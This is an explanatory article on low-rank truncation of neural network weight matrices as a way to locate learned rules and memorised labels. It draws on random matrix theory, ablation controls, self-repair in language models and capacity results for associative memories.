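# Where learned correlations reside in neural network weights: evidence from low-rank truncation at inference

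## Weight matrices, singular values and the truncation experiment

Low-rank truncation simplifies a trained neural network by splitting a table of its weights into pieces, ranking them by size and discarding the smallest. Engineers use it to save memory. Researchers also use it as a probe, deleting some of the pieces and running the network again without retraining to see which abilities it has lost. If the network still recognises new images but no longer gives the wrong labels it had memorised for a few old ones, the deleted pieces appear to have stored those labels. The reliability of that inference depends on exactly what the experimenter deleted and what the result is compared with.

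### What a weight matrix does

A neural network is a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying an input vector x by a weight matrix W, a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry of the output vector Wx is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the right answers. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

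A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of such layers would be equivalent to a single matrix.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. They represent text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with one vector for each token. Attention moves information between these vectors, while the feed-forward layers process each vector separately. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) describes the standard arrangement, in which three attention matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value is passed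 to the first, and a fourth matrix maps the result back. The feed-forward layer has an input matrix and an output matrix, so each block (one attention layer and one feed-forward layer) has six matrices that an experimenter might truncate. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a running total passes through the network. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts that total into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

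Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network answers correctly. Test accuracy is the same share on examples withheld from training. A network can do well on its training examples by learning a rule or by memorising them one at a time, but only the rule helps on the test examples. Experimenters often sharpen this contrast by adding label noise, which means shuffling the labels of some training examples. No rule predicts the shuffled labels, so the network can fit them only by memorising them.

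A learned correlation here is any regularity in the training data that shows up in the network's outputs. It may be a general rule about the shapes of digits, an association between a single image and its wrong label, or a tendency to follow one phrase with a common word. The correlation resides in whichever part of the weights the behaviour depends on.

The weights alone do not show how important each piece of a matrix is. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, consider a network of two matrices with a ReLU between them. Multiplying the first matrix by any positive number b and dividing the second by b leaves the network's function unchanged, but it multiplies the first matrix's singular values by b and divides the second's by b. They also trained 100 small digit classifiers and reset individual layers to their values from before training.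 Many of the networks kept their accuracy, particularly when the reset layer was one of the middle ones. The paper criticizes scores that grade a network from its weights without running it, whereas truncation does run the network. Its results are still a reason not to infer a piece's importance from its singular value.

### Splitting a matrix by size

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

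W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece, or component, has an input direction v, an output direction u and a non-negative size σ, the singular value. By convention, the singular values are numbered from largest to smallest, starting with σ₁. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. A component multiplies the amount of the input that lies along v by σ and outputs the result along u. Deleting the component removes that result from the output, so the damage depends on the inputs as well as on σ.

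The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Truncation to rank k keeps the k components with the largest singular values (the leading components) and drops the rest (the trailing components). Terminology varies between papers, and Sharma and colleagues call the trailing components "higher-order". Spectral energy is the sum of the squared singular values, and the share of it that remains after truncation measures how close the truncated matrix is to the original.

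Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, proved that no matrix of rank k is closer to W than W's truncation to rank k, where distance is the square root of the summed squares of the entry-by-entry differences. The squared distance between W and its truncation equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. The truncation is the only closest matrix of rank k unless the last singular value kept equals the first one dropped.

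Their matrices held people's scores on psychological tests, and they already wondered whether the components could be interpreted as separate abilities. They thought this interpretation would be appropriate if two groups of people, given the same tests, produced the same components on the test side, which requires more evidence than a close fit. The theorem gives every entry of the matrix equal weight, regardless of what the matrix is used for.

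### A two-by-two example

A small classifier shows how much can go wrong with truncation. Its weight matrix W has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), with the first output for class A and the second for class B, and it picks the class with the larger output. The input (1, 0) belongs to class A and gives (3, 1), while the input (0, 1) belongs to class B and gives (1, 3). Before truncation, the classifier gets both right, each by a margin of 2.

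The singular values are 4 and 2. The leading component is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which responds only to the sum of the two inputs. The trailing component has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and responds only to their difference. The spectral energy is 16 + 4 = 20, so truncating W to rank one keeps 80% of it. By Eckart and Young's theorem, no other rank-one matrix is closer to W.

The truncated matrix sends both inputs to (2, 2), a tie, so it cannot distinguish the classes. The trailing component alone, with 20% of the energy, sends (1, 0) to (1, −1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 1), classifying both correctly by the full margin of 2. The leading component carried only what the two classes have in common, so the class distinction lay entirely in the trailing component that truncation removed.

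Trained networks can behave the same way. In the networks described in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), truncating every matrix outside the output layers to rank 50 kept about 88% of the energy but reduced accuracy to chance. Accuracy began to recover only at around 80 to 100 components per matrix.

### Saving memory and finding a location

In practice, most truncation is done to compress networks, not to locate learned correlations. According to the web note *Matrix compression*, storing an m-by-n matrix takes mn numbers, while storing its rank-k truncation takes k(1 + m + n). A 512-by-512 matrix therefore takes 262,144 numbers in full and 51,250 at rank 50, and truncation saves space only up to rank 255. According to O'Neill (2020), compression is usually judged by accuracy relative to model size, and engineers commonly retrain the smaller network to recover lost accuracy.

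Retraining would spoil an experiment meant to locate learned correlations, because the surviving weights could relearn what the deleted ones had supplied. Saving storage doesn't matter in such an experiment either. An experimenter may keep only the trailing components, even though they can take nearly as much space as the original matrix and would be a poor choice for compression. The experiment aims to explain the fall in accuracy that compression tries to avoid. Good compression results are still weak evidence about location, because they show that a small network can do the job, perhaps after more training, but not what the discarded parts did in the large one.

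### What to delete, and what it tests

Spectral ablation is the general name for setting any chosen group of singular values to zero. The common designs differ in the group chosen:

- keep the leading components and delete the rest, which is truncation proper;
- keep only the trailing components;
- delete one band, such as the middle tenth, and keep everything on either side.

The experiments also differ in how much of the network they truncate. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) truncates one named layer in each of three image classifiers and reports test accuracy at every cut-off. It compares these cut-offs with one derived from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a formula for the singular values of a purely random matrix. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) truncates every layer at once, from full rank down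 to a single component. Two components per layer were enough for an easy version of a digit task, but a harder version needed more. Truncating every layer shows how much the whole network can spare, but small errors in early layers pass through every later one, so the total damage cannot be traced to a particular layer, as it can when only one matrix is truncated.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a part as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the part is removed, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. Deleting a band therefore tests whether it is necessary, while keeping only that band tests whether it is sufficient, given that the rest of the network is still in place.

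Truncation tests whether the leading components are sufficient and whether the trailing ones are necessary. If accuracy survives, the leading components are sufficient and the trailing ones are unnecessary. If accuracy collapses, the leading components are insufficient and something among the trailing ones is necessary. Truncation cannot show whether the leading components are necessary or whether the trailing ones are sufficient. Testing that requires a second run that removes the leading components and keeps the trailing ones. Together, the two runs have four possible outcomes.

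| Leading components alone | Trailing components alone | What follows for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Leading components are necessary and sufficient |
| Fails | Works | Trailing components are necessary and sufficient, as in the two-by-two example |
| Works | Works | Either group is sufficient and neither is necessary |
| Fails | Fails | Both groups are necessary and neither is sufficient |

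In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare cases like the last two to logic gates. When an output needs either A or B, removing just one has no effect, so a search that deletes one component at a time misses both. When it needs both A and B, removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, yet many published truncation curves come from only one of the two runs.

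Even a clean result in the first row of the table is limited evidence about where the rule is stored. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an ablation establishes the effect of that particular edit on the inputs tested, but not that the edited part is the only possible source of the behaviour. They checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Truncation can support the claim that the leading components are sufficient for test accuracy, but it does not establish that the rule is stored only in those components, as "the rule is stored in the leading components" implies.

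### Controls

Deleting any part of a network usually does some harm. To test a claim about where a correlation resides, experimenters should therefore first compare the deletion with the removal of an equal number of random directions from the same matrix. One random draw is not enough, because the harm can vary widely between draws. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tests this on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In one model and task, removing the heads thought to be important lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. Ten random removals of the same number of heads from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average, but single draws ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1.

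The comparison should also involve changes of equal size. In the two-by-two example, deleting the trailing component changes W by a distance of 2 and destroys the classifier. Halving the leading singular value, from 4 to 2, also changes W by a distance of 2, but the resulting matrix, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), still classifies both inputs correctly with the same margin. Since the changes are equal in size, the difference in damage must come from their directions.

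Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, applied both controls to ten open-weight language models. Xu sorted the singular directions of the unembedding into twenty bands and removed what was distinctive about each text's final vector within a band. Xu then made the same removal in eight random subspaces with as many directions, and rescaled each random change to match the length of the band's change. Changes in the band with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than the random changes did, but raised the loss several times as much. In every model, truncating the unembedding by singular value also raised the loss more than random truncation to the same rank. Xu attributes this to the few tokens that are serious candidates for the next word. A large share of the difference between the two leading candidates,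 several times what chance would give, lies along directions in which the vocabulary as a whole varies little. The small example is an extreme case, since its two classes differ only in the smaller component.

A claim about where a correlation is stored also needs the loss alongside the accuracy, because accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Suppose the trailing singular value in the example falls from 2 to 1 instead of to 0. Both answers stay right and accuracy stays at 100%, but the margin halves. If the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, the loss per example rises from 0.13 to 0.31. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this problem at both very low and very high accuracy in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model scored 0.0% on simple sums, so no deletion could lower its accuracy further,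 and 99.5% on a copying task, where a large loss of confidence could leave every answer unchanged. The log-probability of the right answer could still change on both tasks.

Huang also picked the most influential heads on one half of the copying examples and measured them on the other half, to avoid counting heads that had scored well by chance. Deleting one of the top five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads picked at random. The effect was real, but it remained doubtful whether it was specific to copying. Once the heads' effect on the sums was subtracted, their advantage over random heads was not statistically significant, and it shrank in a larger rerun. This matters for locating correlations because a component whose removal harms every task may serve a general function, such as keeping the numbers in a workable range, without storing any particular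 correlation.

Truncation sets the deleted component's output to zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for part of a network. If the inputs to a matrix have a large average along some direction v, deleting the matrix's component along v shifts the layer's output by roughly the same amount for every input, and later layers receive vectors unlike any in training. Xu avoided this by replacing the deleted part's output with its average, which amounts to truncating the matrix and correcting the layer's constant term. Plain truncation makes no such correction, so the shift may cause some of the damage.

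### Compensation by later layers

Deleting part of a layer can also understate how much that part contributes, because other parts of the network may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. If a head's own output adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but deleting the head lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one text to the next, and they doubted that it had a single explanation. Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the running total. When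 a deletion shrinks the total, the rescaling amplifies what is left.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this account in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that certain later components counteract a component's signal all the time, so deleting that component only removes the signal they were counteracting and doesn't switch anything on.

To test this they needed to weaken a signal gradually. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute, and asked for a verdict. In each model one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set those neurons to chosen doses, written λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value for the statement, at λ = −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between, with no information about which is which. For each later direction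 r they measured its contribution E to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose, and γ is a fixed slope. γ is negative for a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the signal fades, and positive for a relay, which passes the signal on. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A component that stayed inactive until the signal had dropped far enough should have produced a bend instead of a line. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the audited compensation, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

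The straight line also helps to explain why earlier measurements were so noisy. Setting a neuron to zero gives a dose that depends on the neuron's normal values for that pair of statements, rather than λ = 0, so one experiment mixes many doses that the experimenter did not choose.

The same caution applies to deleting a singular component. Truncating one matrix removes the component's contribution, but parts of the network that normally counteract the component then subtract less, so the measured fall in accuracy is the net of the two effects. A small fall is therefore poor evidence that the component held little. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly notes that redundant pathways can make a feature dispensable under ablation even though the network normally uses it. Truncating every matrix at once also weakens the compensating parts, but then we can't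 tell which layer mattered. The unembedding largely avoids this problem because no layer follows it, which is one reason Xu's measurements are easier to interpret than most.

It is uncertain how much compensation to expect elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task at a single answer position, and they chose directions that had a readable connection with words for truth and falsehood. They did not truncate whole matrices, and a three-layer digit classifier has far fewer places where compensation could occur. Shrinking a group of singular values in steps, instead of deleting the group outright, would at least show whether the damage grows in proportion or appears all at once.

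## What theory predicts about where learned structure appears

Weight matrices usually start out random, so their initial singular values reflect only chance. Random matrix theory predicts the range of these values. If a singular value falls outside that range after training, its component probably contains learned structure. But learned structure can also lie inside the range.

### The singular values of pure noise

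The Marchenko–Pastur law applies to matrices whose entries are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite variance. Take such a matrix with N rows and M columns, where M is at most N, and let q = M/N. The standard deviation of the entries times √N gives a convenient unit of noise. As the matrix grows with q fixed, its singular values fill the range from 1 − √q to 1 + √q in these units, with density

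g(x) = √((x² − a²)(b² − x²)) / (πqx),

where a and b are the two ends of the range. Researchers call the singular values in this range the bulk and any others outliers.

An untrained 1,024-by-512 matrix whose entries have standard deviation 1/32 has a noise unit of exactly 1, because the square root of 1,024 is 32. With q = 0.5, its singular values run from about 0.29 to 1.71. The largest is nearly six times the smallest, even though no component reflects anything learned and their ranking by size is due to chance.

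### Whether a singular vector looks random

The singular vectors allow a separate test. In a large random matrix, the entries of a singular vector of length m follow the Porter–Thomas distribution, a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of each trained vector's entries and the Porter–Thomas cumulative distribution. The standard tables for this test do not apply because the squares of the entries must add up to 1, so the entries are not quite independent. Staats and colleagues therefore drew 50,000 random unit vectors and took the p-value to be the share with a gap at least as large as the trained vector's.

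They applied the test to a fully connected classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a random matrix, p-values averaged over 15 neighbouring vectors stay near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the first hidden layer, the averaged p-values fell more than two standard deviations below 0.5 for singular values above 2.3, which covered 14.3% of the vectors. A Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted to the same layer ended at about 2, so the two tests gave roughly the same upper limit for the noise.

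Many vectors in the bulk looked more random than vectors from a purely random matrix. Staats and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that singular vectors be at right angles to one another. The entries of the learned vectors had a clearly nonzero average, which forced the averages of the other vectors closer to zero than expected by chance. When Staats and colleagues added ten such components to a purely random matrix, the mean p-value rose from about 0.5 to 0.71.

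The test ignores the order of a vector's entries, so shuffling the entries of the most informative vector in a network would destroy its function without changing its p-value. Although a low p-value is good evidence of learned structure, a high one is therefore poor evidence that there is none. This matters because Staats and colleagues found that memorised labels depend partly on components that have high p-values.

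### A signal added to noise

To predict where a learned correlation should appear, theorists write the trained matrix as

W = W₀ + noise.

Here W₀ is the learned part, which has only a few nonzero singular values. (Despite the subscript, it is not the matrix at initialisation.) One might expect the singular values of W₀ to turn up unchanged among those of W, but the noise inflates them. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved where they end up in the limit of large matrices. In noise units, a signal of size s produces a singular value v with

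v² = (1 + s²)(q + s²) / s².

Here v is the size at which a signal appears, not an input direction. For a square matrix, q = 1, so a signal of size 2 gives v² = 5 × 5 / 4 = 6.25, and v = 2.5. Stronger signals shift less, so a signal of size 10 appears at 10.1.

The noise also rotates the singular vectors. The same theorem gives the squared overlap between the true and observed directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For a square matrix, the squared overlap is 1 − 1/s² on both the input and output sides. At s = 2 it is 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees.

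Together, the two formulas give the share of a correlation that its own outlier contains. When the whole matrix multiplies a unit vector along the signal's true input direction, the output's component along the signal's true output direction is s, apart from a negligible contribution from the noise. The outlier alone gives v times the overlap, which is s − 1/s³ for a square matrix. The outlier's share of the correlation is therefore 1 − 1/s⁴, and the rest is spread over other components.

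| Signal size s (square matrix) | Leading singular value | Squared overlap on each side | Share of the signal in its own component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00, the edge of the bulk | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 5 | 5.20 | 0.96 | 99.8% |

So even a correlation that produces a visible outlier can lie mostly in the bulk. At s = 1.1, truncating to the outliers would keep the component the signal produced but lose two thirds of the signal.

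Researchers who want to undo the inflation solve the formula for s. Writing A = v² − q − 1, the solution is

s² = ½ (A + √(A² − 4q)).

With q = 1 and v = 2.5, A is 4.25, the inner square root is 3.75, and s² = ½ × 8 = 4, which returns the original signal of 2. Staats and colleagues (2022) print this formula without the ½, which gives 2.83. That cannot be right, because it is larger than 2.5, the inflated value the formula is meant to correct. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* includes the ½. The omission is probably a misprint, because Staats and colleagues describe large values moving down slightly when they used the formula to filter trained networks, whereas the printed version would move them up by about 40%.

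### Correlations too weak to leave the bulk

The first row of the table illustrates a general limit. A signal produces an outlier only if its size exceeds q^(1/4), which is 1 for a square matrix and about 0.84 for the 1,024-by-512 example. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi showed that below this threshold the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, so the signal cannot be detected from the list of singular values. They also showed that, for a single signal below the threshold, the overlap between its direction and the leading singular vector falls to zero.

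A network could still use a signal too weak to be detected as an outlier. Suppose the 1,024-by-512 matrix contains a signal of size 0.8, and an input of length 1 arrives along the signal's input direction. The signal contributes 0.8 along its output direction. The noise produces an output of length about 1, but spreads it over 1,024 directions, so only about 1/32, or 0.03, falls along the signal's output direction. If the next layer has learned to respond to that direction, it receives the signal at more than 25 times the strength of the noise. Outlier detection is harder because it must also find the direction among all those in which noise might happen to be large.

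The threshold depends on the kind of noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also analyzed noise that is a random square orthogonal matrix, which rotates vectors without stretching them and whose singular values all equal 1. Even the weakest signal then produces one singular value above the bulk and one below it. A signal of size 1 produces singular values of 1.62 and 0.62, while all the others stay at 1. The smallest singular value then comes from learned structure, so discarding it as noise would remove some of that structure.

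All these formulas assume that the noise is independent of the signal and that the number of signals stays fixed as the matrix grows. Training breaks the first assumption, because each update depends on the current weights, including their random part. It can also break the second, since a network that memorises thousands of labels may need thousands of weak signals. Some large networks have heavy-tailed spectra, in which the singular values thin out gradually with no clear edge.

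### Deleting everything below the threshold

If the bulk were only noise, the network should still work without it. Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*. They measure an example's margin, which is the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means the network classifies the example correctly.

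Their starting point needs no randomness. Deleting every singular value below a cut-off t changes a layer's output by at most t times the length of its input. Each later layer can stretch that change by at most its own largest singular value, and the gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times the change in the whole list of scores. Multiplying these together gives

change in margin ≤ √2 × t × (length of the layer's input) × (product of the later layers' largest singular values).

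Any example whose margin exceeds the bound keeps its right answer. In a small network with one hidden layer, the bound was about 6.5, and many examples had margins well above that. In deep networks, the bound can grow so large that it guarantees nothing.

The main theorem uses the random matrix model to improve on this. It assumes that the layer's matrix is the sum of a noise matrix with independent entries and a fixed number of signals of different sizes, all above the detection threshold. It also assumes that the singular values and vectors of the sum follow limits of the kind Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved, as they do for Gaussian noise, and that the network applies the absolute value function between layers. Under these conditions, if an example's margin exceeds a certain level, deleting every singular value in the bulk leaves the example correctly classified with a probability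 that approaches 1 as the layer widens.

The required margin does not shrink to zero, because its main term depends on the distance between the truncated matrix and the true signal. The tilt and inflation of the outliers suggest that these two matrices differ. Berlyand and colleagues simulated a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix with five signals of sizes 30 to 70 and found a distance of about 1, compared with 2 for the edge of the noise. Using this distance instead of the noise edge halves the main term of the simple bound. The remaining terms vanish in wide layers only if certain sums of absolute values, over the layer's inputs and the later weights, stay bounded, but in a dense random layer these sums grow with the square root of the width.

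The theorem assumes that every signal exceeds the detection threshold, which is its most restrictive condition for locating correlations. This assumption excludes the weak but usable correlations described above, so the theorem cannot show that the bulk of a trained matrix doesn't contain any of them.

Their numerical tests mostly address a different question, because they pruned during training. Every seven passes through the data, they fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law, deleted a growing share of the singular values below its upper edge, and continued training. On handwritten digits, the pruned fully connected networks reached about 98.5% test accuracy with 43% to 49% fewer weights, while the unpruned ones reached only 70% to 85%, which is weak for this task. Berlyand and colleagues attribute the gain to easier optimisation, since the pruned networks also had a lower training loss. Convolutional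 networks, which slide small filters across an image, did slightly worse with pruning than without. The closest they come to a direct test is a plot showing that one network's training accuracy changed little from just before to just after each deletion. However, each deletion removed only part of the bulk, and the network had trained with earlier deletions in place.

The experiments in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* are more direct, because they truncate trained networks. They cover a fully connected classifier and two convolutional networks, AlexNet and an enlarged LeNet, with each filter bank reshaped into a matrix. The cut-off depends on the noise level, which the paper estimates in two ways. One method matches the middle 60% of the singular values to the values that the law predicts, and the other smooths the whole histogram and fits the law's curve to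 it. The choice of method made little difference. In LeNet's second convolutional layer, trained on CIFAR-10, the methods counted 51 and 54 outliers among 250 singular values, and truncating every layer of that network gave 76.3% test accuracy with either method.

The paper also proposes a score for cut-offs, based on the predicted overlap between the observed singular vectors and those of the hidden signal. The prediction is accurate when the assumed model of the matrix is true. For synthetic 100-by-200 matrices with a signal of size 3, the predicted squared overlap was 0.939 and the actual one was 0.940. The true signal in trained networks is unknown, so the evidence there is a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 between the score and test accuracy as more components are retained. This is modest support, because almost any two quantities that rise and level off over the same range will correlate.

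Two of the results fit the model poorly. The model assumes a small, fixed number of signals, but the first layer of the fully connected network had 51 outliers among its 1,024 singular values when trained on digits and 226 when trained on CIFAR-10. When the digit network was trained with 256 examples per step instead of 64, fewer singular values left the bulk, and deleting the bulk lowered test accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%, so something in the bulk was useful. Signals that had not yet grown past the threshold would explain the loss, although the experiment does not rule out other causes. The paper also chose networks that favoured the model, since statistical tests had rejected heavy tails for them.

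### Size is not importance

A cut-off based on the weights alone ignores the inputs, which also determine how much damage a deletion does. Since the components' output directions are at right angles, the squared errors from different deleted components add up without cross terms:

expected squared output error = sum over removed components of (singular value)² × (mean squared input along that direction).

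Suppose one component has a singular value of 10 and a mean squared input of 0.01, while another has a singular value of 1 and a mean squared input of 4. Deleting the first causes a mean squared error of 10² × 0.01 = 1, and deleting the second causes an error of 1² × 4 = 4. Deleting the second causes four times as much error, even though its singular value is a tenth as large, because its mean squared input is 400 times larger.

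Ranking a weight matrix's components by singular value is right when the inputs are equally strong in every direction, because the squared output error is then proportional to the sum of the squared singular values removed. Hidden layers rarely receive such inputs. After a ReLU, for example, no entry is negative, so the input vectors have a large mean. Methods that weight the decomposition by the inputs correct for this.

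The formula also shows that a bulk that is harmless to delete can still hold most of a layer's spectral energy. In the 1,024-by-512 example, the noise has a spectral energy of about 512, while a signal of size 2 produces an outlier with an energy of 5.6. If inputs were equally strong in every direction, deleting the bulk would remove about 99% of the layer's squared output. The deletion can be harmless only if the network's real inputs lie mostly along the outliers or if most of the bulk's output has little effect on later layers. Both conditions depend on the data and the rest of the network, so they can't be checked from the singular values alone.

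The formula needs no assumption about noise and is exact for the output of a single layer. But it weights output errors equally in all directions, while the network's answer may depend on only a few of them.

### How many facts a matrix can hold

Memorised facts are hard to describe as a few strong signals in noise, because there can be far more facts than components. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied the simplest version of this problem, in which a single d-by-d matrix must link each of p random input vectors to its own random output vector, as one might link cities to countries. The matrix turns an input into a new vector, and each candidate output is scored by how well it matches that vector. The correct output must score higher than the other p − 1.

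For large matrices, the greatest number of facts satisfies

p ln p / d² = ½.

The term d² is the number of adjustable weights, and the factor ln p arises because each answer is a choice among p candidates. With d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,500 facts, more than 46 per component. Small memories store somewhat more than the formula predicts, because capacity approaches the predicted value slowly as d grows.

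Limiting the rank reduces capacity less than proportionally. If a memory uses only a fraction κ of the possible rank, its capacity is the full-rank capacity multiplied by the share of spectral energy in the leading fraction κ of components of a square random matrix. This lowers the full-rank value of ½ to about 0.31 at a quarter of full rank and 0.45 at half (the paper prints 0.46). At d = 1,000, a memory of rank 250 can still hold about 30,000 facts, with each component serving many of them.

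Near capacity, the theory also predicts that the singular values of the optimal full-rank memory follow the same curve as those of a square matrix of pure noise. Trained memories matched this curve closely. An outlier test on such a matrix would find no signal, even though every weight helps store facts.

The reason is easier to see in a cruder memory built with the Hebbian rule, which adds up one rank-one piece per fact, the product of its output vector and its input vector. If a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix stores 10,000 facts this way, each piece has a singular value of about 1,000, while the other pieces together act as noise with a scale of about 3,160. Relative to that noise, each fact's signal has size 0.32, far below the detection threshold of 1, so none of the facts produces an outlier singular value. The matrix still recalls every fact, because the right output scores about 10 standard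 deviations above the average wrong one, while the best of 10,000 wrong outputs typically reaches only about 4.

The Hebbian rule reaches only a quarter of the optimal capacity. Its scores for correct answers vary widely, so some fall too low as the memory fills. The optimal matrix raises each correct answer's score just above that of the strongest competitor. This small margin should make a nearly full memory fragile under truncation, but Giorlandino and colleagues did not derive a truncation curve. Their results on rank apply to matrices optimised at the lower rank, whereas truncation lowers the rank of a matrix optimised at full rank.

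They proved the rank formula for a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of competing outputs. The original problem can store at least as many facts, but it is an open question whether it can store more at reduced rank. They report that Barnfield and colleagues separately proved the same result for the original problem at full rank. The use of random vectors is a larger departure from practice. A language model's vectors for related words resemble one another, so real facts can share structure that random vectors exclude.

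### A rule and its exceptions

The memory has no rule to learn, but most networks must learn rules and exceptions together. In English, for example, the past tense of "jump" follows a rule ("jumped"), but that of "go" is an exception ("went"). *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a solvable model of this problem. Each input is a list of d random numbers, labeled +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a fixed rule, the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers. With probability ε, it is a coin toss. The learner isn't told which labels follow the rule. It must apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the coin-toss labels of inputs it was trained on.

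A linear classifier cannot both learn the rule and fit the coin-toss labels well. If it found the rule's exact weights, it would get half of the coin-toss labels wrong. Changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, only trades one kind of error for the other.

Adding many fixed nonlinear features removes most of the conflict. In high dimensions, only the strengths of the features' linear part, μ₁, and nonlinear part, μ⋆, matter. The linear part captures the rule. Two different random inputs are nearly at right angles, so the nonlinear part contributes almost nothing to their similarity, but it does contribute to each input's similarity to itself. Each training example thus has a feature that is practically its own, which the learner can use to fit that example's label without disturbing its other predictions.

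The balance between the parts decides the outcome. For a learner that minimises squared error, Farné and colleagues found one ratio at which perfect recall and the best achievable rule learning coincide:

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

When 10% of labels are set by coin toss, the ratio is about 1.03, so the two parts should be almost equally strong. If the linear part is stronger, the learner can do just as well on the rule, but only with regularisation that makes it forget some exceptions. If the linear part is weaker, the learner recalls the exceptions perfectly but does worse on the rule. With about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the lowest error on new inputs was 20.8%, close to the theoretical minimum of 20.1%. With the hinge loss, another common training objective, the two optima are close but not identical.

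This is the best theoretical reason to expect rules and exceptions to be stored in different kinds of components. A rule uses directions that many examples share, so training can build it into a few strong components. An exception needs a direction that belongs to one example, so many exceptions need many weak components. But this prediction doesn't follow directly from the model, because its features are fixed and training adjusts only a single list of weights, which has no spectrum to truncate. Its inputs are also unstructured noise, unlike images or text.

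To test the effect of learned features, Farné and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images. Cats and dogs kept their correct labels, and 1,228 cars received random ones. The researchers then froze each network's features and refitted only the final linear readout at different strengths of regularisation. With random features, the readout that best separated new cats from new dogs failed to reproduce the labels assigned to a substantial fraction of the cars. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the best readout still gave every car its assigned label. One linear readout could therefore recover the rule and all the exceptions from the same features. Because the experiment varied only the readout, it does not show where in the earlier weights the network had stored the cars' labels.

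## A three-layer digit classifier truncated throughout training

If training builds rules into a few strong components and exceptions into many weak ones, a truncated network should lose some of its correct answers on training data but few on test data. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, found roughly this pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which they truncated after every pass through the training data. They concluded that only the leading components help the network with new images and that the rest probably supply answers that are right by accident. Their measurements show that the leading components were enough for test accuracy, but are much weaker evidence that the rest supplied only accidentally right answers.

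### The effective correlation space

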